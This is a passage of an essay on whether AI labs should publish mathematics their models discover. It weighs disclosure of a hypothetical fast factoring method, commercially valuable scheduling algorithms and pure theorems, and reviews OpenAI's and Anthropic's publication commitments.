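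Deciding to publish these attacks was easy, because nobody uses HAWK yet and the full versions of AES and LEA are still safe. Publishing them was also normal in cryptography, where researchers improve ciphers by attacking them in public. Using an unreleased model to find them was less usual. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that Anthropic had still not released the model, so other cryptographers couldn't use it to test their own ciphers.

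A fast factoring method would be far harder to handle. Anyone who uses RSA publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Someone who recovered the primes could read messages meant for that person and forge their signature. If a lab published such a method, criminals could use it long before every bank, hospital and government had changed its software. This is the case Bridson had in mind, and he is right that the lab shouldn't publish immediately.

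But keeping the method secret indefinitely would be almost as bad. Cocks's four-year lead suggests that someone else would find it, and an attacker who found it would not warn anyone. The lab should privately tell the people who maintain the main encryption software, then publish on a set date that gives them reasonable time to replace RSA. Replacements exist because cryptographers have spent years preparing for large quantum computers, which could also factor quickly. The US standards agency approved its first quantum-resistant schemes in 2024.

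The lab could prove it had the method without revealing it, by factoring large numbers that other people had chosen. That would persuade reluctant companies to upgrade. But every competitor and intelligence agency would also learn that a fast method exists, so the lab should probably demonstrate it privately first.

The hardest decision is whom to tell first. Anthropic gave advance copies of its July results to the US government and to industry partners, which did no harm because the attacks were impractical. An intelligence agency that received a working attack on RSA might prefer to use it and ask the lab to stay quiet, as IBM agreed to do in the 1970s. The lab would do better to tell independent cryptographers in several countries at the same time, so that no single government could bury the result. Anthropic has acknowledged that researchers need to decide what to do if a model breaks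 a system in use, but left that decision to future discussions among academics, governments and industry.

The exception for dangerous methods may also grow as models improve. Today a lab could perhaps publish a new theorem about prime numbers and leave out the factoring method that follows from it. But if any good model could work out the method from the theorem in an afternoon, the lab would have to withhold the theorem too.

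### A much faster scheduling algorithm

Suppose instead that a model finds a much better way to assign crews to flights or jobs to computers. Publishing it would harm only the lab's finances, so the exception for dangerous secrets doesn't apply. The exception for intellectual property might, but it is hard to use because the proof that a fast algorithm exists usually consists of the algorithm, so publishing the proof would reveal the method.

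In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google had already been using the rule for over a year, and it recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. The delay in announcing it is hard to object to, because the rule was engineering for one company's machines. If AlphaEvolve had instead found a general theorem about how well any scheduling algorithm can perform, keeping it private for a year would have been hoarding.

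AT&T's patent on a mathematical method is a better model for the general case. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar, who worked at AT&T's Bell Labs, published a fast new method for linear programming, which airlines use to plan crews and routes. AT&T patented the method and sold a system based on it for millions of dollars, while keeping some details of its software private. Some mathematicians objected to the patent, but they could read the theorem and its proof, and within a few years researchers had developed a family of competing methods from the same ideas.

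A lab might not get such a patent today. American courts have become stricter about patents on abstract ideas run on ordinary computers, and Article 52 also excludes methods of doing business, which could include planning flights. The rules that stop companies from owning mathematics may, in this case, give them more reason to keep it secret.

OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the closest test of whether the company would hoard mathematics. Engadget notes that the result could in theory lead to faster algorithms, but OpenAI still released the output on the first day. This is encouraging but weak evidence. An algorithm can be fast enough to disprove the hypothesis and still be too slow to use, so OpenAI may have given up nothing of commercial value. Anthropic also had a disproof, so OpenAI would have gained very little from secrecy.

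A lab that found an algorithm for solving every scheduling problem exactly and quickly would also have solved another Millennium problem, P versus NP, and perhaps broken much of the internet's encryption. Many scheduling problems are NP-hard, so a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for thousands of other problems, including factoring. The lab would then have a good safety reason to keep the algorithm secret while it made a fortune from it. Outsiders should be most insistent on a publication date in a case like this, because the lab would benefit from a long delay.

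### A theorem with no known use

Neither of Bridson's exceptions covers a theorem that nobody knows how to use, because publishing it can't hurt anyone and the lab has no product to protect. The lab did pay for the computing, but only about $100 to $1,000 for each October result, by a rough outside estimate. Its model also learned mathematics from centuries of theorems that other people published without charging for them.

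Any theorem could turn out to be useful or dangerous later. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory and that nobody was likely to for many years. Cocks built his secret cipher on it 33 years later, using a theorem from the eighteenth century. If a possible future use were enough to justify secrecy, a company could keep all its mathematics secret. A company that wants to withhold a theorem should have to name a particular use and explain the harm, at least to an outside expert who can keep a secret.

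OpenAI wrote in September that new mathematical discoveries "may result in a wide range of applications", and that it was therefore important to be careful in deploying models that make them. This is a sensible reason to test a model before selling it, but would be a poor reason to withhold a theorem about infinite groups, and OpenAI did not use it that way.

Leaving pure theorems unpublished still harms other people. A doctoral student could spend three years proving a result that a lab had kept on a server since before she started. The lab would gain almost nothing from her wasted work, so the most likely reason for not publishing would be neglect. Somebody has to choose which results to release, check them and answer complaints, and the lab would probably get to the least interesting theorems last.

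### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

Neither company appears to have promised to publish all the mathematics its models find. OpenAI's firmest commitment in its October 6 statement was to improve the papers in future releases. It also said it was working to release the model behind the results and would update its standards for disclosing major advances. It could do all of this and still leave most of its theorems unpublished. Anthropic's plan to publish its remaining attacks on ciphers covers only a handful of results.

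AGMAI's recommendation that labs release significant results as soon as possible is broader, but it is only advice. OpenAI openly rejected the group's request to stop testing internal models on advanced problems, because it considers such tests important for developing its tools. It could reject the advice on publication just as easily.

OpenAI's voluntary promise of openness weakened within eight years. When it began as a nonprofit in 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In its 2018 charter, it said that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training method, and cited competition as one reason. Those statements were about AI research rather than mathematics, but the same pressures would apply to a valuable algorithm.

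A contract would be harder to abandon. The Simons Foundation, which manages the fund for AI and mathematics, could ask each company to deposit every checked proof with an independent body within a month. The body would publish each proof after six months unless a panel of outside experts agreed it was dangerous. The companies might refuse, particularly over algorithms that save them money. Even if they signed, outsiders would struggle to catch a lab that left out a proof, because they can't search its computers for theorems they have never heard of. The contract would work best if the lab's researchers could report a missing proof without losing their jobs.
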